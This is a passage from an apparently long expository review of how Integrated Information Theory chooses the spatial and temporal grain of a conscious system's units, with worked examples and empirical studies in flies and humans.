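| Informativeness (bits) | 0.424 | 0.424 |
| Intrinsic information | 0.383 | 0.142 |
| Informativeness relative to the cut system (bits) | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Integrated information | 0.014 | 0.005 |

Selectivity is low for causes because 00 is almost equally likely to have followed 00, 01 or 10. The cut in the table severs both connections, from A to B and from B to A. Cutting either one alone loses half as much, so all three cuts tie on loss per severed connection. Albantakis and colleagues break such ties by choosing the cut with the largest total loss, which gives the published φ_s of 0.005 rather than 0.0026.

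A single unit has no parts to separate, so its φ_s is the lower of its intrinsic effect information and its intrinsic cause information. For the macro unit α in its off state, these are 0.863 and 0.788, so φ_s is 0.788.

### What makes up a macro unit

The definition of a macro unit includes its constituents, its update grain τ (the number of micro updates in one macro update), and a mapping that assigns 0 or 1 to every sequence of states the constituents can go through in τ updates. With n constituents, there are 2^(nτ) sequences and 2^(2^(nτ)) − 2 mappings that use both values.

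The fourth is a share of the background. If a macro unit spans several updates, its influence can pass through a background unit and reach another macro unit within a single macro step. The procedure counts this as the first macro unit's influence if the background unit is in that macro unit's share. The shares of different units in a system may not overlap, because the effects of any background unit in both shares would count twice.

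Every unit must have exactly two states. For micro units, Marshall and colleagues argue that a third state would require an internal mechanism to distinguish it from the others, so the unit would not be the finest one. For macro units, the argument is that the mechanisms separating a third state from the first two lie inside the unit, so cuts between macro units do not affect them. The analysis would then attribute the micro units' causal power to the macro system.

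Treating A and B as one unit with four states shows how large the error could be. This unit has no parts to cut, so its φ_s equals its intrinsic information, which is 1.79 in state 11 and 0.142 in state 00. Treated as two units, A and B have a φ_s of 1.67 and 0.005 in those states. Treating any group of units as one could raise its score in this way, because it skips the test for integration. This is a good reason to limit the number of states, though a limit of three would also restrict the problem. The case for exactly two also depends on the claim that a unit needs at least two states to have causes and effects.

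The rule excludes some descriptions that causal-emergence research allows. Hoel's groups of three neuron-like cells, each of which is inhibited, receptive or bursting, cannot be intrinsic units. The rule also excludes describing A and B by how many of them are on, which had the highest EI of the descriptions compared earlier.

A macro unit may also consist of smaller macro units, which Marshall and colleagues call meso units. In their illustration, four micro units form two meso units, and these two form one macro unit. The meso units update once every four micro updates and the macro unit once every two meso updates, so the macro unit's update grain is eight micro updates.

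Intermediate levels restrict the choice of mapping. Four micro units with an update grain of one can form a macro unit directly through 65,534 mappings. If they first form two pairs, there are 14 mappings for each pair and 14 for the pair of pairs, or 2,744 combinations. Grouping all four directly therefore gives more ways to reach a high φ_s at the macro level, but it requires all four to be integrated as one system. This gets harder as groups grow, because intrinsic information spreads over more states and weak points in the connections become more likely. Marshall and colleagues conjecture that large systems may need a hierarchy of meso units to have a high φ_s at all, and note that such hierarchies are common in biology.

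### Which groups may act as units

A group of micro units can form a macro unit only if its constituents, treated as a system, have a φ_s above zero. Their φ_s must also exceed that of every other valid system that could be built from some or all of the same micro units and background share, at an update grain no longer than the macro unit's own. Marshall and colleagues call such a group "maximally irreducible within".

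They illustrate the condition with four units, A, B, C and D, all off. Each unit comes on with probability 0.05 if all its inputs are off, plus 0.05 if it is already on. A and C each add 0.6 to the other's probability when on, as do B and D. The candidate macro units are A with B and C with D, and the strength of the link within these pairs varies between the three versions of the example. The paper gives the values 0.024, 0 and 0.005, and the others follow from the same formulas.

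| Probability that A and B add to each other | φ_s of A alone | φ_s of A and B | May A and B form a unit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.024 | 0 | no |
| 0.01 | 0.024 | 0.005 | no |
| 0.25 | 0.023 | 0.17 | yes |

The first row shows why the condition is necessary. Without links between A and B or between C and D, the model consists of two separate systems, A with C and B with D. One could still define a macro unit that is on when A and B are both on, and another that is on when C and D are both on. Each would then influence the other through two independent channels. The macro system can only be cut between its two units, which severs both channels, so its φ_s is about 0.29. Separating A and C from B and D would sever no connections and show that the system is not integrated, but that cut runs through the inside of both macro units. The condition on units excludes these macro units before the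 macro system is compared with other candidates.

A unit does not need to have more φ_s than the larger systems to which it belongs. A unit that did would itself be a complex and could not be part of another. Among the groups that satisfy the condition, the units chosen are the set that gives the whole system the most φ_s.

The condition compares a system's φ_s with that of its parts, so a very weak link between units can be enough. A and B in the second row fail with a φ_s of 0.005 because each has a higher φ_s alone, while the original two-unit system passes with the same value because neither unit has any φ_s alone. The macro unit α then has a φ_s of 0.788, over 150 times that of the two-unit system it is built from.

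This creates a discontinuity. In the two-unit system, a unit that is off comes on with probability 0.06 if the other is on, and 0.05 if both are off. If the first probability were also 0.05, the φ_s of the pair in state 00 would be exactly zero, α would not be admissible, and nothing in the system would have any integrated information. At 0.0501, α is admissible and has a φ_s of 0.788, out of a maximum of 1 for a single unit. The highest φ_s therefore jumps, whereas it stayed almost the same when the winning grain switched in the previous section. Marshall and colleagues introduce the condition partly to prevent macro units from being built out of "nearly nothing", but it does not set a minimum strength for the links inside a unit.

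The last condition is that a micro unit can contribute to only one macro unit, either as a constituent or as part of its background share, but not both. The rule applies only within a system, so two separate complexes may use the same background units.

### From micro updates to a macro TPM

Marshall and colleagues compute the macro TPM in four steps. They reject the more obvious method, which follows the micro TPM for as many updates as the macro step lasts and then translates the results into macro states, because it can include influences that do not belong to the macro units.

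1. **Remove the connections that would count twice.** Suppose a system has three macro units, J, K and L, and J influences L only by way of the micro units inside K. Those micro units already count as K's constituents, so they cannot also serve as J's messengers. When calculating the next state of L, one therefore keeps all the inputs to L's own micro units and replaces the inputs to the micro units of J and K with noise. K still affects L, but only through the state K is in at the start of the step. A background unit in J's share keeps its inputs from J and from the rest of that share, and loses all others.
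2. **Calculate the probabilities of sequences.** For a macro unit with an update grain of τ, one multiplies the altered micro probabilities over τ updates. This gives the probability of each sequence of micro states from each starting state.
3. **Average out the background.** For effects, one starts the background units in their present states and then lets them change during the macro step, so that they can pass influences on. For causes, one infers their state just before the present macro state began to form.
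4. **Translate sequences into macro states.** For each macro unit, one adds up the probabilities of all the sequences that its mapping labels 1. To set the system to a macro state, one puts its micro units through every sequence that fits that state, equally often, and averages the results. Multiplying the probabilities for the separate units gives the macro TPM.

The background has to be averaged out between the second and fourth steps. Averaging it out earlier would prevent background units from passing anything on during a macro step. If it were left until after the fourth step, the translation into macro states would have to cover the background too, which contains no macro units from the system's own perspective.

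For example, a macro unit with an update grain of two might be on only if A and B were both on at each of the last two updates, which is one of the 16 possible sequences. Once on, it stays on with probability 0.9025 × 0.9025, or 0.81, the chance that A and B both stay on for two more updates. The other fifteen sequences count as off, including the three in which both units have only just come on. The two-unit system rarely produces these three, but they make up a fifth of the weight, and each gives the macro unit a 0.81 chance of coming on next. The macro unit therefore goes from off to on with probability 0.16, compared with 0.003 for α. Its φ_s when off is 0.58, well below α's 0.788.

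Because connections have been removed, the macro TPM need not predict what the macro units will do. If J acts on L through the inside of K, a forecast of L should include that route. The TPM is meant to give the causal power that the macro units have over one another as units, and Marshall and colleagues accept that frameworks with other aims will construct it differently. This aim also explains why α can win in IIT even though it fails Hoel's check for consistency with the micro dynamics.

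### The search itself

A valid system consists of valid units, but a macro unit is valid only if its constituents together have a higher φ_s than every valid system inside it. To avoid this circularity, the search works upwards from micro units, which are all valid from the start. One calculates φ_s for every set of micro units. Any set with a higher φ_s than every system inside it can provide the constituents of a macro unit, with any update grain and mapping and any permitted share of the background. One adds these macro units to the available units, and they form new candidate systems, some of which can provide the constituents of still larger units. One repeats this until no new units appear, which Marshall and colleagues say must happen eventually because units cannot overlap.

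The next step is to compare the φ_s of all the admissible systems and pick out the complexes as already described. For A and B with an update grain of one, the candidates are A alone, B alone, the pair, and the 14 versions of a macro unit, which reduce to seven because swapping the labels "on" and "off" makes no difference. The number of candidates grows very fast with more units and longer update grains.

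Each unit's mapping also depends on the whole system, because it must maximize the φ_s of the complex, not of the unit. So whether a burst of activity in a group of neurons counts as "on" could depend on how the rest of the complex is connected, even if nothing inside the group has changed.

### What earlier versions did differently

*Intrinsic units* presents the third version of this method. The first, in *Can the macro beat the micro?*, used coarse-grained macro units. In *Black-boxing and cause-effect power*, Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi (2018) added black boxes, each with a single output unit, and compared systems by Φ, as IIT then required.

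| | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity compared | Φ | φ_s |
| States of a macro unit | two or more | exactly two |
| Mapping | state of one output unit | any mapping to 0 or 1 |
| Update grain | the same for all macro units | can differ between units |
| Where the cuts run | between micro units | between the system's own units |
| Test of each unit's integration | none of its own | more φ_s than anything inside it |

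The most important change is where the method cuts a macro system to test its integration. The 2018 version cut between micro units, even where this meant cutting through a macro unit. If a macro unit lumped together unconnected micro units, some cut would separate them without affecting the system, and Φ would be zero, so the method needed no separate test for units. But the method was supposed to describe the system from its own perspective, in which macro units have no internal parts, and cutting through them contradicts that. The 2026 version therefore cuts only between units and tests each unit's constituents beforehand.

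Applying the older kind of cut to α with the IIT 4.0 formula would cut between A and B, and α's φ_s in its off state would be about 0.02 instead of 0.788. That is still more than the 0.005 for A and B as separate units, but most of α's lead comes from the rule against cutting inside it.

The 2018 method also looked for local maxima of Φ. Two systems were neighbours if they differed by one step, such as one added micro unit, one micro unit moved to another group, or one more micro update in the macro step. Any system with a higher Φ than all its neighbours counted as having definite borders and a definite grain, so the same matter could form several such systems. The 2026 version counts only the overall maximum.

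*Intrinsic cause-effect power* has since changed the formula for φ_s too. Its example is a unit that always keeps its present state, which IIT 4.0 gives a φ_s of 1. An experimenter can set the unit to on or off and see that it copies itself, but left alone it has only one possible future, so it has no alternatives among which to make a difference. The revised formula adds a quantity called intrinsic differentiation, which for effects is −log₂ p(e|s), the improbability of the effect state in bits. It is 0 if the effect is certain. φ_s can no longer exceed the differentiation on either the effect or the cause side, so a system needs some unpredictability to have a high φ_s.

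Marshall and colleagues use the IIT 4.0 formula for the grain search, and the revised formula changes the result of their smallest example. When α is off, it stays off with probability 0.997, which caps its φ_s at 0.004. A and B as separate units have a φ_s of 0.005, which the revision does not change. A macro unit still wins in state 00 with an update grain of one, but the winner is now a unit that is off only when A and B are both off, whereas α is also off in states 01 and 10. This unit has a φ_s of 0.148, limited by its own differentiation. The mapping that defines a unit is thus sensitive to details of a formula that is still under revision.

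### A new winner at each update

The search finds the winning grain for one moment only, because the winner can change with the system's state. As already seen, α wins in state 00 and the two micro units win in state 11. The conditions on units also depend on the state, because they compare values of φ_s. The table adds states 01 and 10, and its values are calculated with the IIT 4.0 formula and an update grain of one.

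| State | A alone | B alone | A and B as two units | α | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.788 | α |
| 01 | 0.235 | 0 | 0 | not admissible | A |
| 10 | 0 | 0.235 | 0 | not admissible | B |
| 11 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 1.67 | 0.90 | A and B |

In state 01, A is off and B is on. The effect state of the pair is 00, but B being on makes A slightly less likely to stay off. Cutting the connection from B to A therefore doesn't make the effect state less likely, and the pair has a φ_s of zero. Its constituents fail the test, so α is not admissible, although its φ_s would be 0.788 if calculated from its macro TPM alone. Because the condition on units overrides the ranking by φ_s, A on its own wins with less than a third of that value.

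When left to run, the two-unit system is in state 01 or 10 for about one update in ten, and it usually returns to 00 at the next update. According to IIT, its substrate would shrink from two micro units to one and then expand again.

A large system's winning grain could be steadier than this if one grain leads by a wide margin in all the states the system normally passes through, but the procedure does not guarantee it. Macro units that span many updates do not slow the changes either, because their states can still change with every micro update. Marshall and colleagues assume a constant TPM only for convenience. They expect the TPM of a real substrate to change at every update, in which case each new search would start from a different TPM as well as a different state.

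## In which small systems does a coarser grain win, and why?

Marshall and colleagues built three small systems in which a macro description has a higher φ_s than any set of micro units. For each system they picked a state, calculated φ_s for every set of micro units with the IIT 4.0 formula, and compared the highest value with the φ_s of a system of macro units.

| System and state | Best set of micro units | Macro description | φ_s of the macro description |
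|---|---|---|---|
| Two units, both off | both units, 0.005 | one unit, on only if both are on | 0.788 |
| Four units, all off | either of two pairs, 0.044 | two units, each a coarse-grained pair | 1.004 |
| Eight units, all on | a ring of four, 0.135 | two black boxes of four units, over two updates | 1.118 |

### A unit that copies itself

The two-unit system consists of A and B, which together form the macro unit α. This macro unit switches from off to on with probability 0.0028 and stays on with probability 0.9025.

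Marshall and colleagues describe α as a noisy COPY gate, which repeats its input, and its input is its own previous state. Noise often switches on A or B alone, but α changes from off to on only if both units come on at the same update, which hardly ever happens.

They call this the smallest possible example, because a single micro unit can never gain from a coarser grain. A macro unit made from one micro unit could only group successive updates. The system is Markovian, so the unit's present state can affect its state two updates later only through the state in between, and each update adds noise. If a unit keeps its state with probability 0.9 at each update, it is in the same state two updates later with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82, so its φ_s falls from 0.76 to 0.59. A longer time step can't make up for this by improving integration, because a single unit has no parts to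 cut.

### Two coarse-grained pairs

The four-unit system is a square, with A beside B in the top row and C beside D in the bottom row. If all four units are off, each comes on with probability 0.05. The probability rises by 0.01 if the unit itself is on, by 0.1 if its neighbour in the same row is on, and by 0.8 if both units in the other row are on. Each unit is therefore roughly an AND gate that takes its inputs from the other row.

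When all four units are off, φ_s is 0.020 for the whole set, 0.044 for either row and 0.004 for A alone. The four units cannot form one macro unit directly, because each row has a higher φ_s than the whole set. Each row can form a macro unit because its φ_s is higher than that of its members. Marshall and colleagues define α as on when A and B are both on, and β as on when C and D are both on.

| α now | β now | Chance that α is on next |
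|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0.007 |
| on | off | 0.026 |
| off | on | 0.79 |
| on | on | 0.92 |

The probabilities for β mirror these, so the two macro units roughly copy each other.

Marshall and colleagues give two reasons for such gains. Grouping can reduce noise and degeneracy, so that a state specifies its cause and effect with more certainty, and it can make the system harder to divide. The formula for φ_s multiplies two corresponding quantities, selectivity and the information lost at the weakest cut. In the two-unit and four-unit systems, the cause side has the lower value and so determines φ_s.

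| Description | Selectivity for the cause | Bits lost at the weakest cut | φ_s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (two-unit system) | 0.335 | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| α (two-unit system) | 0.911 | 0.865 | 0.788 |
| A, B, C and D (four-unit system) | 0.129 | 0.156 | 0.020 |
| A and B (four-unit system) | 0.282 | 0.157 | 0.044 |
| α and β (four-unit system) | 0.699 | 1.436 | 1.004 |

A lone unit such as α has nothing to cut, so the formula compares it with chance instead.

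Selectivity is low for the four separate units because nine previous states, those in which neither row is fully on, could each have led to all four being off. The macro description merges all nine into one state, with α and β both off. It also makes the effects less noisy. All four units stay off with probability 0.81, whereas α and β both stay off with probability 0.99, because a single unit coming on no longer counts as a change.

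The four separate units are also easy to divide. When everything is off, switching on A alone raises B's chance of coming on by 0.1 and does nothing to C and D, which respond only if A and B are both on. Cutting the outputs of A and C therefore has little effect. In the macro description, the only possible cuts run between α and β, and each severs a strong connection.

The macro description is 5.4 times as selective as the four separate units and loses 9.2 times as much at its weakest cut. In the two-unit system, the factors are 2.7 and 57. Most of the gain in that system comes from integration, and it depends on the rule against cutting inside a macro unit.

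*Can the macro beat the micro?* had already shown in 2016 that Φ, the measure IIT then used, can peak at a macro grain. The systems were simplified networks of neuron-like units with noise or degeneracy, and the macro units came from averaging over groups of units and over successive updates. Φ was higher at the macro grain because of greater selectivity.

### What black boxes can do that averaging cannot

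Averaging works when the units in a group are similar. A neuron's synapses, cell body and axon have different functions, which averaging would obscure. In 2018, Marshall and colleagues therefore tried grouping units into black boxes instead.

Their simplest example has three exclusive-or (XOR) gates, each taking its inputs from the other two. Every signal passes through a COPY gate, which delays it by one update, so there are nine gates in total, all of them off. Φ depends on the system's mechanisms, which are gates or sets of gates whose present state constrains the system's past and future in a way that their parts do not.

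At the micro grain, only the three XOR gates are mechanisms. A COPY gate that is off specifies its past input but not the next state of the XOR gate it feeds, which also depends on a second COPY gate. The two COPY gates together specify that next state, but each already specifies its own past input, so the pair adds no information about the past and is not a mechanism either. It is possible to make a cut that damages only one mechanism, and Φ is 0.25.

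Φ rises to 1.875 when each XOR gate is put in a black box with the two COPY gates that feed it, and the box's state is the state of the XOR gate after two updates. The mechanisms are then the three pairs of boxes. If two boxes are off, all three must have been in the same state before, and the third box will be off next. Each mechanism is as strong as an XOR gate was at the micro grain, but the mechanisms overlap, so every cut damages all three.

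There was no noise to remove, so the gain comes from integration alone. Averaging would have failed because it would treat a box with only one COPY gate on the same as a box with only the XOR gate on, although the XOR gate will be on next in the first case and off in the second.

A coarser grain does not always give a higher Φ. The 2018 paper also describes 55 NOR gates in five groups of eleven. A NOR gate is on only when all its inputs are off. Φ is 0.453 for the separate gates. It falls to 0.080 when they form 20 boxes that compute AND or OR over two updates, and rises to 2.333 when each group of eleven is one box that computes the majority of its three inputs over four updates. In a model of the proteins that control cell division in fission yeast, only about 0.2 percent of the 124,176 macro descriptions had any Φ in a typical state.

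*A macro agent and its actions* (2020) applies the same method to the network of a simulated agent. The network's Φ is 0.032 at the micro grain and higher when its units are grouped into black boxes. The weakest cut severs the same connection at both grains. At the micro grain, this affects only the two units the connection joins, but at the macro grain it also weakens the influence of other boxes.

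The eight-unit system from 2026 introduces black boxes into the current version of IIT. It has two mirror-image halves, A to D and E to H. A and B each tend to copy G, in the other half, and C tends to come on if A or B is on. Likewise, E and F each tend to copy C, and G tends to come on if E or F is on. A signal from C reaches G after two updates and returns to C after four. D is more likely to come on when more of A, B and C are on, and it weakly influences A and B. Each unit is also slightly more likely to be on if it was on at the previous update.

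Each half forms a macro unit whose state depends only on its output unit, C or G, over two updates. One update would be too short because the signal from G would have reached A and B but not C. Over two updates, the halves roughly copy each other. At the micro grain, the best system is a ring of four units, A, C, E and G, with a φ_s of 0.135. Marshall and colleagues explain that a break between the halves disturbs the copying severely, and a break inside a half only moderately. The macro system can be cut only between the halves.

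The macro description depends on D, even though D seems to do little for the copying. A, B and C send signals in one direction only, so without D's feedback the half would have a φ_s of zero and could not form a macro unit. The 2026 rules would exclude the XOR boxes from 2018 for the same reason, because signals run from their COPY gates to their XOR gate and never back.

### Systems that must supply their own alternatives

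All the φ_s values above come from the IIT 4.0 formula. *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (preprint October 2025, journal publication April 2026) revises that formula to cap φ_s at the system's intrinsic differentiation. The network of three XOR gates has only one possible future, so under the revised formula its φ_s would be zero both as nine gates and as three black boxes.

A single unit now scores highest with a moderate amount of noise. *Intrinsic cause-effect power* gives a maximum of 0.427, reached when the unit keeps its state with probability 0.744. In larger systems, the maximum can occur at greater uncertainty. If a system of ten units favours one next state and spreads the remaining probability evenly over the others, its intrinsic information peaks when the favoured state has a probability of 0.25.

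The paper also reanalyzes the two-unit system, varying the probability *p* that a unit comes on when both are off. It reports that α beats the separate units only if *p* is above 0.096, though the printed formulas give a crossover nearer 0.056. In the original example *p* is 0.05, so α loses, although another macro unit still wins.

The four-unit system changes in the same way. α and β both stay off with probability 0.986, which caps their joint φ_s at 0.020, below the 0.044 of either row of micro units. Counting a row as on when at least one of its units is on gives a macro system with a φ_s of 0.21, so a coarser grain still wins, but with different macro states. If φ_s is supposed to determine a conscious system's units and states, changing the formula can have large consequences even when a macro grain still wins.

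The cap also undermines the argument that a single micro unit cannot gain from a longer time step. The table shows the results of both formulas for the unit that keeps its state with probability 0.9 at each update.

| Micro updates per step | Chance of being in the same state a step later | φ_s, IIT 4.0 formula | φ_s, revised formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.820 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
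| 3 | 0.756 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.705 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

A longer step still adds noise, but under the revised formula a very reliable unit benefits from it, and its φ_s is highest over three updates. *Intrinsic cause-effect power* makes the related general point that grouping can give a macro unit alternatives even when its micro units are almost deterministic. A coarser grain can therefore help by adding noise, not only by removing it as before.

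### How far the examples go

The values of 1.004 and 1.118 are lower bounds, because Marshall and colleagues checked every set of micro units in the four-unit and eight-unit systems but only one promising macro description of each. This shows that some macro description beats the micro grain under the IIT 4.0 formula, but not which one scores highest. In the four-unit system, the two rows alone allow 14 × 14, or 196, pairs of mappings at an update grain of one. In the eight-unit system, each half has 256 possible sequences of states over two updates, which allows about 10⁷⁷ mappings. Marshall and colleagues tested all 14 mappings for the two-unit system, but only at an update grain of one.

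Each result is also specific to one state. If all units in the four-unit system are on, the IIT 4.0 formula gives 2.9 for the separate units and 1.6 for α and β. Each unit then strongly affects the others, so the micro description no longer has an easy place to cut.

The systems are tiny, and their designers chose the wiring so that a coarser description would do well. They also wrote the TPMs, so they knew every transition probability exactly and could assume the probabilities were constant over time. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that nobody will have such knowledge of a real substrate, and that their principles can at most guide the search for likely candidates. According to the 2018 paper, an exhaustive search is feasible only for systems of fewer than ten micro units, unless the system has symmetries to exploit. Leung and Tsuchiya (2022), in *Emergence of Integrated Information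 at Macro Timescales in Real Neural Recordings*, describe the existing demonstrations as simple systems of logic gates, and look for the effect in recordings from living brains.

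## What grain do these measures give for the brain?

Nobody has calculated φ_s for a brain, so the grain that IIT's rule would select is still unknown. Marshall and colleagues leave open whether the units are synapses, neurons, groups of neurons or something finer, and whether a unit's state over a millisecond, a tenth of a second or a second is what matters. To illustrate the theory, they assume that the units are minicolumns and suggest that the update grain might then be about 30 milliseconds. In 2014, Tononi and Koch favoured neurons over about 100 milliseconds.

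### Where the 30 milliseconds come from

The figure comes from research on perception. People tend to perceive two stimuli as simultaneous if they arrive less than about 30 milliseconds apart, and a stimulus that changes faster than this looks static. Marshall and colleagues add that viewers are conscious of the motion in a film shown at 30 frames per second, but not of single neurons firing individual spikes.

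The link between these limits and the update grain is weak. Two flashes might merge in the eye or in early visual processing, before they affect the substrate of consciousness, and people would then see one flash whatever the grain of the substrate. Fine discrimination does not imply a fine grain either. Listeners can locate a sound using differences of a few tens of microseconds between its arrival at the two ears, but they do not hear the delay itself. The brain converts this timing difference into a difference in which neurons are active, which a substrate with a coarse time step could register.

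The perceptual limit also varies. Leung and Tsuchiya note that the rate at which a flickering light starts to look steady depends on the light's size and intensity and on how much else the viewer has to attend to. IIT allows the grain it selects to change with the brain's state, but a brighter light seems unlikely to change the length of the time step.

Another problem is that a macro unit's state can change at any micro update. Suppose a minicolumn counts as on if its neurons have fired at least 50 spikes in the last 30 milliseconds. Two flashes in different places, 10 milliseconds apart, could switch on two minicolumns 10 milliseconds apart. In between, only the first would be on, and IIT would assign this state its own experience. An update grain of 30 milliseconds therefore does not explain why the flashes seem simultaneous, unless the units also update in separate blocks of 30 milliseconds.

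Even a firm link to perception would only fix the time step. Nothing about simultaneity favours minicolumns over neurons or larger groups.

### What a person should not feel

Marshall and colleagues predict from the theory that experience should change only if an intrinsic unit switches its macro state at its own update grain. This prediction does not depend on the 30-millisecond figure. Each unit has only two macro states, "on" and "off", so a great deal of neural activity should make no difference to experience. If a minicolumn has 100 neurons and each either fires or stays silent in every millisecond, there are 2³⁰⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰³) possible firing patterns over 30 milliseconds, and IIT assigns each of them to one of the two states.

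With the threshold of 50 spikes, a rise from 20 to 40 would not change the person's experience, but a rise from 49 to 50 could. Moving a spike by 5 milliseconds within the window would not change it either. Marshall and colleagues accept that such changes in timing or rate may have clear effects on the rest of the brain, so the person might behave differently without feeling any difference at the time.

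The prediction holds only while the same units remain the intrinsic units. In their own smallest example, α stays off when the two-unit system moves from state 00 to 01, but the complex shrinks to A alone. Nobody knows how stable the intrinsic units are in a brain.

Researchers could test the prediction in people who have electrodes in the cortex for medical reasons and can describe what stimulation feels like. They would find a site where stimulation changes experience, then deliver pairs of patterns that differ only in the timing or number of the spikes they evoke there. After each pair, they would ask whether the two patterns felt the same.

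If the site contains a single two-state intrinsic unit and every other unit stays the same, the patterns can produce at most two different experiences, so at least two of any three patterns must feel the same. A person who could reliably tell all three apart by feel would refute the claim that the site is a single two-state unit. This test doesn't require the researchers to know where the boundary between "on" and "off" lies. If they needed to know it, they would have to infer it from the person's reports, and could then assign any two patterns that felt different to different states.

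The experiment would need several controls:

- **The stimulated cells.** Electrodes usually excite many neurons at once, so the researchers would have to record which cells fired and confirm that the activity stayed within one minicolumn.
- **Effects elsewhere.** A change in spike timing may switch other units in the complex a few milliseconds later. A felt difference would then be compatible with IIT, so the comparison should include only trials in which the other units did not switch.
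- **Unconscious discrimination.** People can guess correctly about differences they do not consciously notice. The researchers would have to ask about the experience itself, collect confidence ratings and include trials without stimulation.
- **Missed differences.** A person may feel a difference and forget it before answering. Some pairs should therefore differ enough for people to notice.

Controlling for effects elsewhere is probably the hardest part, because it requires recording from the whole complex, whose borders nobody knows. A positive result would also be hard to credit to IIT alone. If cortical neurons mainly respond to how many spikes they receive over tens of milliseconds, many theories would predict that people do not notice 5-millisecond shifts. IIT's prediction of a sharp boundary between two states is more distinctive.

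### The search for a timescale in fruit flies

Leung and Tsuchiya describe their 2022 study as the first to apply IIT directly to search neural data for a timescale of consciousness. They used recordings from 13 fruit flies, awake and under anaesthesia. A row of electrodes across each brain provided 15 channels of local field potentials, which are voltages summed over many cells' bodies, axons and dendrites. This signal is already much coarser than a single neuron, so they searched over time only.

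As in the earlier study of fruit flies under anaesthesia, they split each channel's voltage at its median and counted how often each state followed each other state. This gave a transition probability matrix (TPM) for each pair of channels, from which they calculated Φ as defined in the 2014 version of IIT. They did this for all 105 pairs and a range of time steps.

They lengthened the time step in two ways. In the "skipping" method, they kept the original signal and compared its state at one moment with its state a set number of milliseconds later. In the "downsampling" method, they averaged the voltage over bins of that length, split the averages at the median, and compared each bin with the next. IIT predicts that Φ will peak at an intermediate time step, longer than an individual spike but shorter than a whole thought.

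| | Skipping | Downsampling |
|---|---|---|
| Φ in awake flies | highest at the shortest steps | highest at the longest steps |
| Φ under anaesthesia | lower, with the same trend | lower, with the same trend |
| Ratio of awake to anaesthetized Φ | peak at about 5 ms | highest at the shortest steps |

Taken literally, the Φ values give the finest grain with the skipping method and the coarsest with downsampling, with no peak in between. An intermediate peak appeared only with skipping, and only after Leung and Tsuchiya divided the awake values by the anaesthetized ones. They reasoned that anaesthesia could serve as a baseline, since any trend that remains without consciousness must come from background activity or the estimation method.

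The peak is also shallow. On the fitted curve, the difference between the logarithms of the two Φ values rises from 0.43 at 1 millisecond to 0.49 at about 5 milliseconds. By eye, the peak lies between 8 and 16 milliseconds, so its position depends on how one fits the curve.

There are two further reasons to doubt that 5 milliseconds is the fly's grain. First, the exclusion postulate compares the integrated information of one brain at different grains, whereas the ratio compares two states of the brain. The ratio could therefore peak because anaesthesia changes the timing of neural activity. *Comprehensive profiling of anaesthetised brain dynamics across phylogeny* reports that anaesthesia shortens the timescales of local activity in humans, macaques, marmosets, mice and nematode worms. If the same happens in flies, the ratio would vary with the time step even if awake Φ had no peak. Second,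 skipping changes only the delay between two brief states, while the update grain of a macro unit is the length of activity that defines its state. Downsampling is closer to that definition, and it gave no intermediate peak.

Leung and Tsuchiya point out that 5 milliseconds lies between two known timescales. Signals take a few milliseconds to travel along axons, and flies stop responding to individual flickers at about 57 per second, or one every 18 milliseconds. The flicker figure comes from electrical recordings of the eye, and Leung and Tsuchiya know of no behavioural evidence that confirms it.

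To investigate why Φ had no peak, they simulated a system of two elements that affect each other after a delay of 10 time steps. Both methods correctly gave the highest Φ at 10. They then let the delay vary between 9 and 11 steps, which made the system non-Markovian. With skipping, the highest Φ fell from about 0.13 to 0.025, but the peak stayed at 10. The peak also remained when they added a third element and left it out of the analysis. So neither a modest dependence on earlier states nor a missing element is enough to hide a peak.

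Real brains depart further from these assumptions. Statistical models of similar recordings from monkeys use 10 or 20 past steps of 5 milliseconds each, so activity up to a tenth of a second earlier may matter. Parts of the brain may also interact at several timescales at once, because short and long connections cause different delays. Longer steps also leave fewer transitions to count, which can make a TPM look more deterministic than it is and raise Φ. This might explain the upward trend with downsampling, but not the downward trend with skipping.

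The estimate also relies on counts from watching the brain rather than setting its states. Leung and Tsuchiya could not hold the other 13 channels fixed, as IIT requires, because too few observations would have been left. An unrecorded neuron that drives both channels could therefore make one appear to influence the other.

### Scales in human and monkey recordings

Researchers who study emergence without IIT have mostly varied the number of variables used to describe the brain, while keeping the time step fixed. In an early study, *Mental States as Macrostates Emerging from EEG Dynamics*, Allefeld, Atmanspacher and Wackermann (2008) grouped the states of a person's EEG (voltages recorded from the scalp) into macro states. They required the sequence of macro states to follow a dynamical rule of its own, and found groups that corresponded to the person's mental states. They think the mental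 and physiological descriptions may be equally adequate, so they do not need to show that one is better.

In *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for causal emergence in functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) data, which track brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. They trained a neural network to compress the activity of 100 brain regions into a few numbers, predict their values at the next scan, and expand the prediction back into 100 regions. Training favoured accurate predictions and a high EI for the compressed description. Because no one intervened on the brains, training approximated equal weighting of states by giving rare states more weight.

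In scans of 830 people watching the same film clip, the gain in EI was largest when the network compressed the whole brain into a single number, to which visual areas contributed most. In 50 people at rest, it was largest with seven numbers. The brain atlas that Yang and colleagues used also has seven subsystems, which may have influenced the result. In the film data, 27 numbers gave better long-range predictions than one but a lower EI than the full description. Yang and colleagues suspect that the network with 27 numbers overfitted the training data.

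They also applied Ψ, the measure that Rosas and co-authors use to detect emergence, to the same data. Every value was negative, so Ψ detected no emergence, but there may still have been some. Ψ is the information that a macro variable carries about its own future minus the information that each part carries about that future. Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* that Ψ subtracts shared information repeatedly. If all 100 regions carry the same information, Ψ subtracts it 100 times. Adding the excess back helped them detect emergence in simulated and real flocking, but they did not test the corrected measure on brains.

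The newest study, *Emergent multiscale organisation of neural dynamics fragments in anaesthesia* (Milinkovic, Seth and colleagues, 2026), uses dynamical independence, Barnett and Seth's measure of how well a macro variable's own past predicts it without help from the micro level. The study analyzed EEG from 14 adults before and during anaesthesia with propofol (four people), xenon (five) or ketamine (five). All became unresponsive, but afterwards the ketamine group described dream-like experiences, while the others reported none apart from one vague sensation under xenon.

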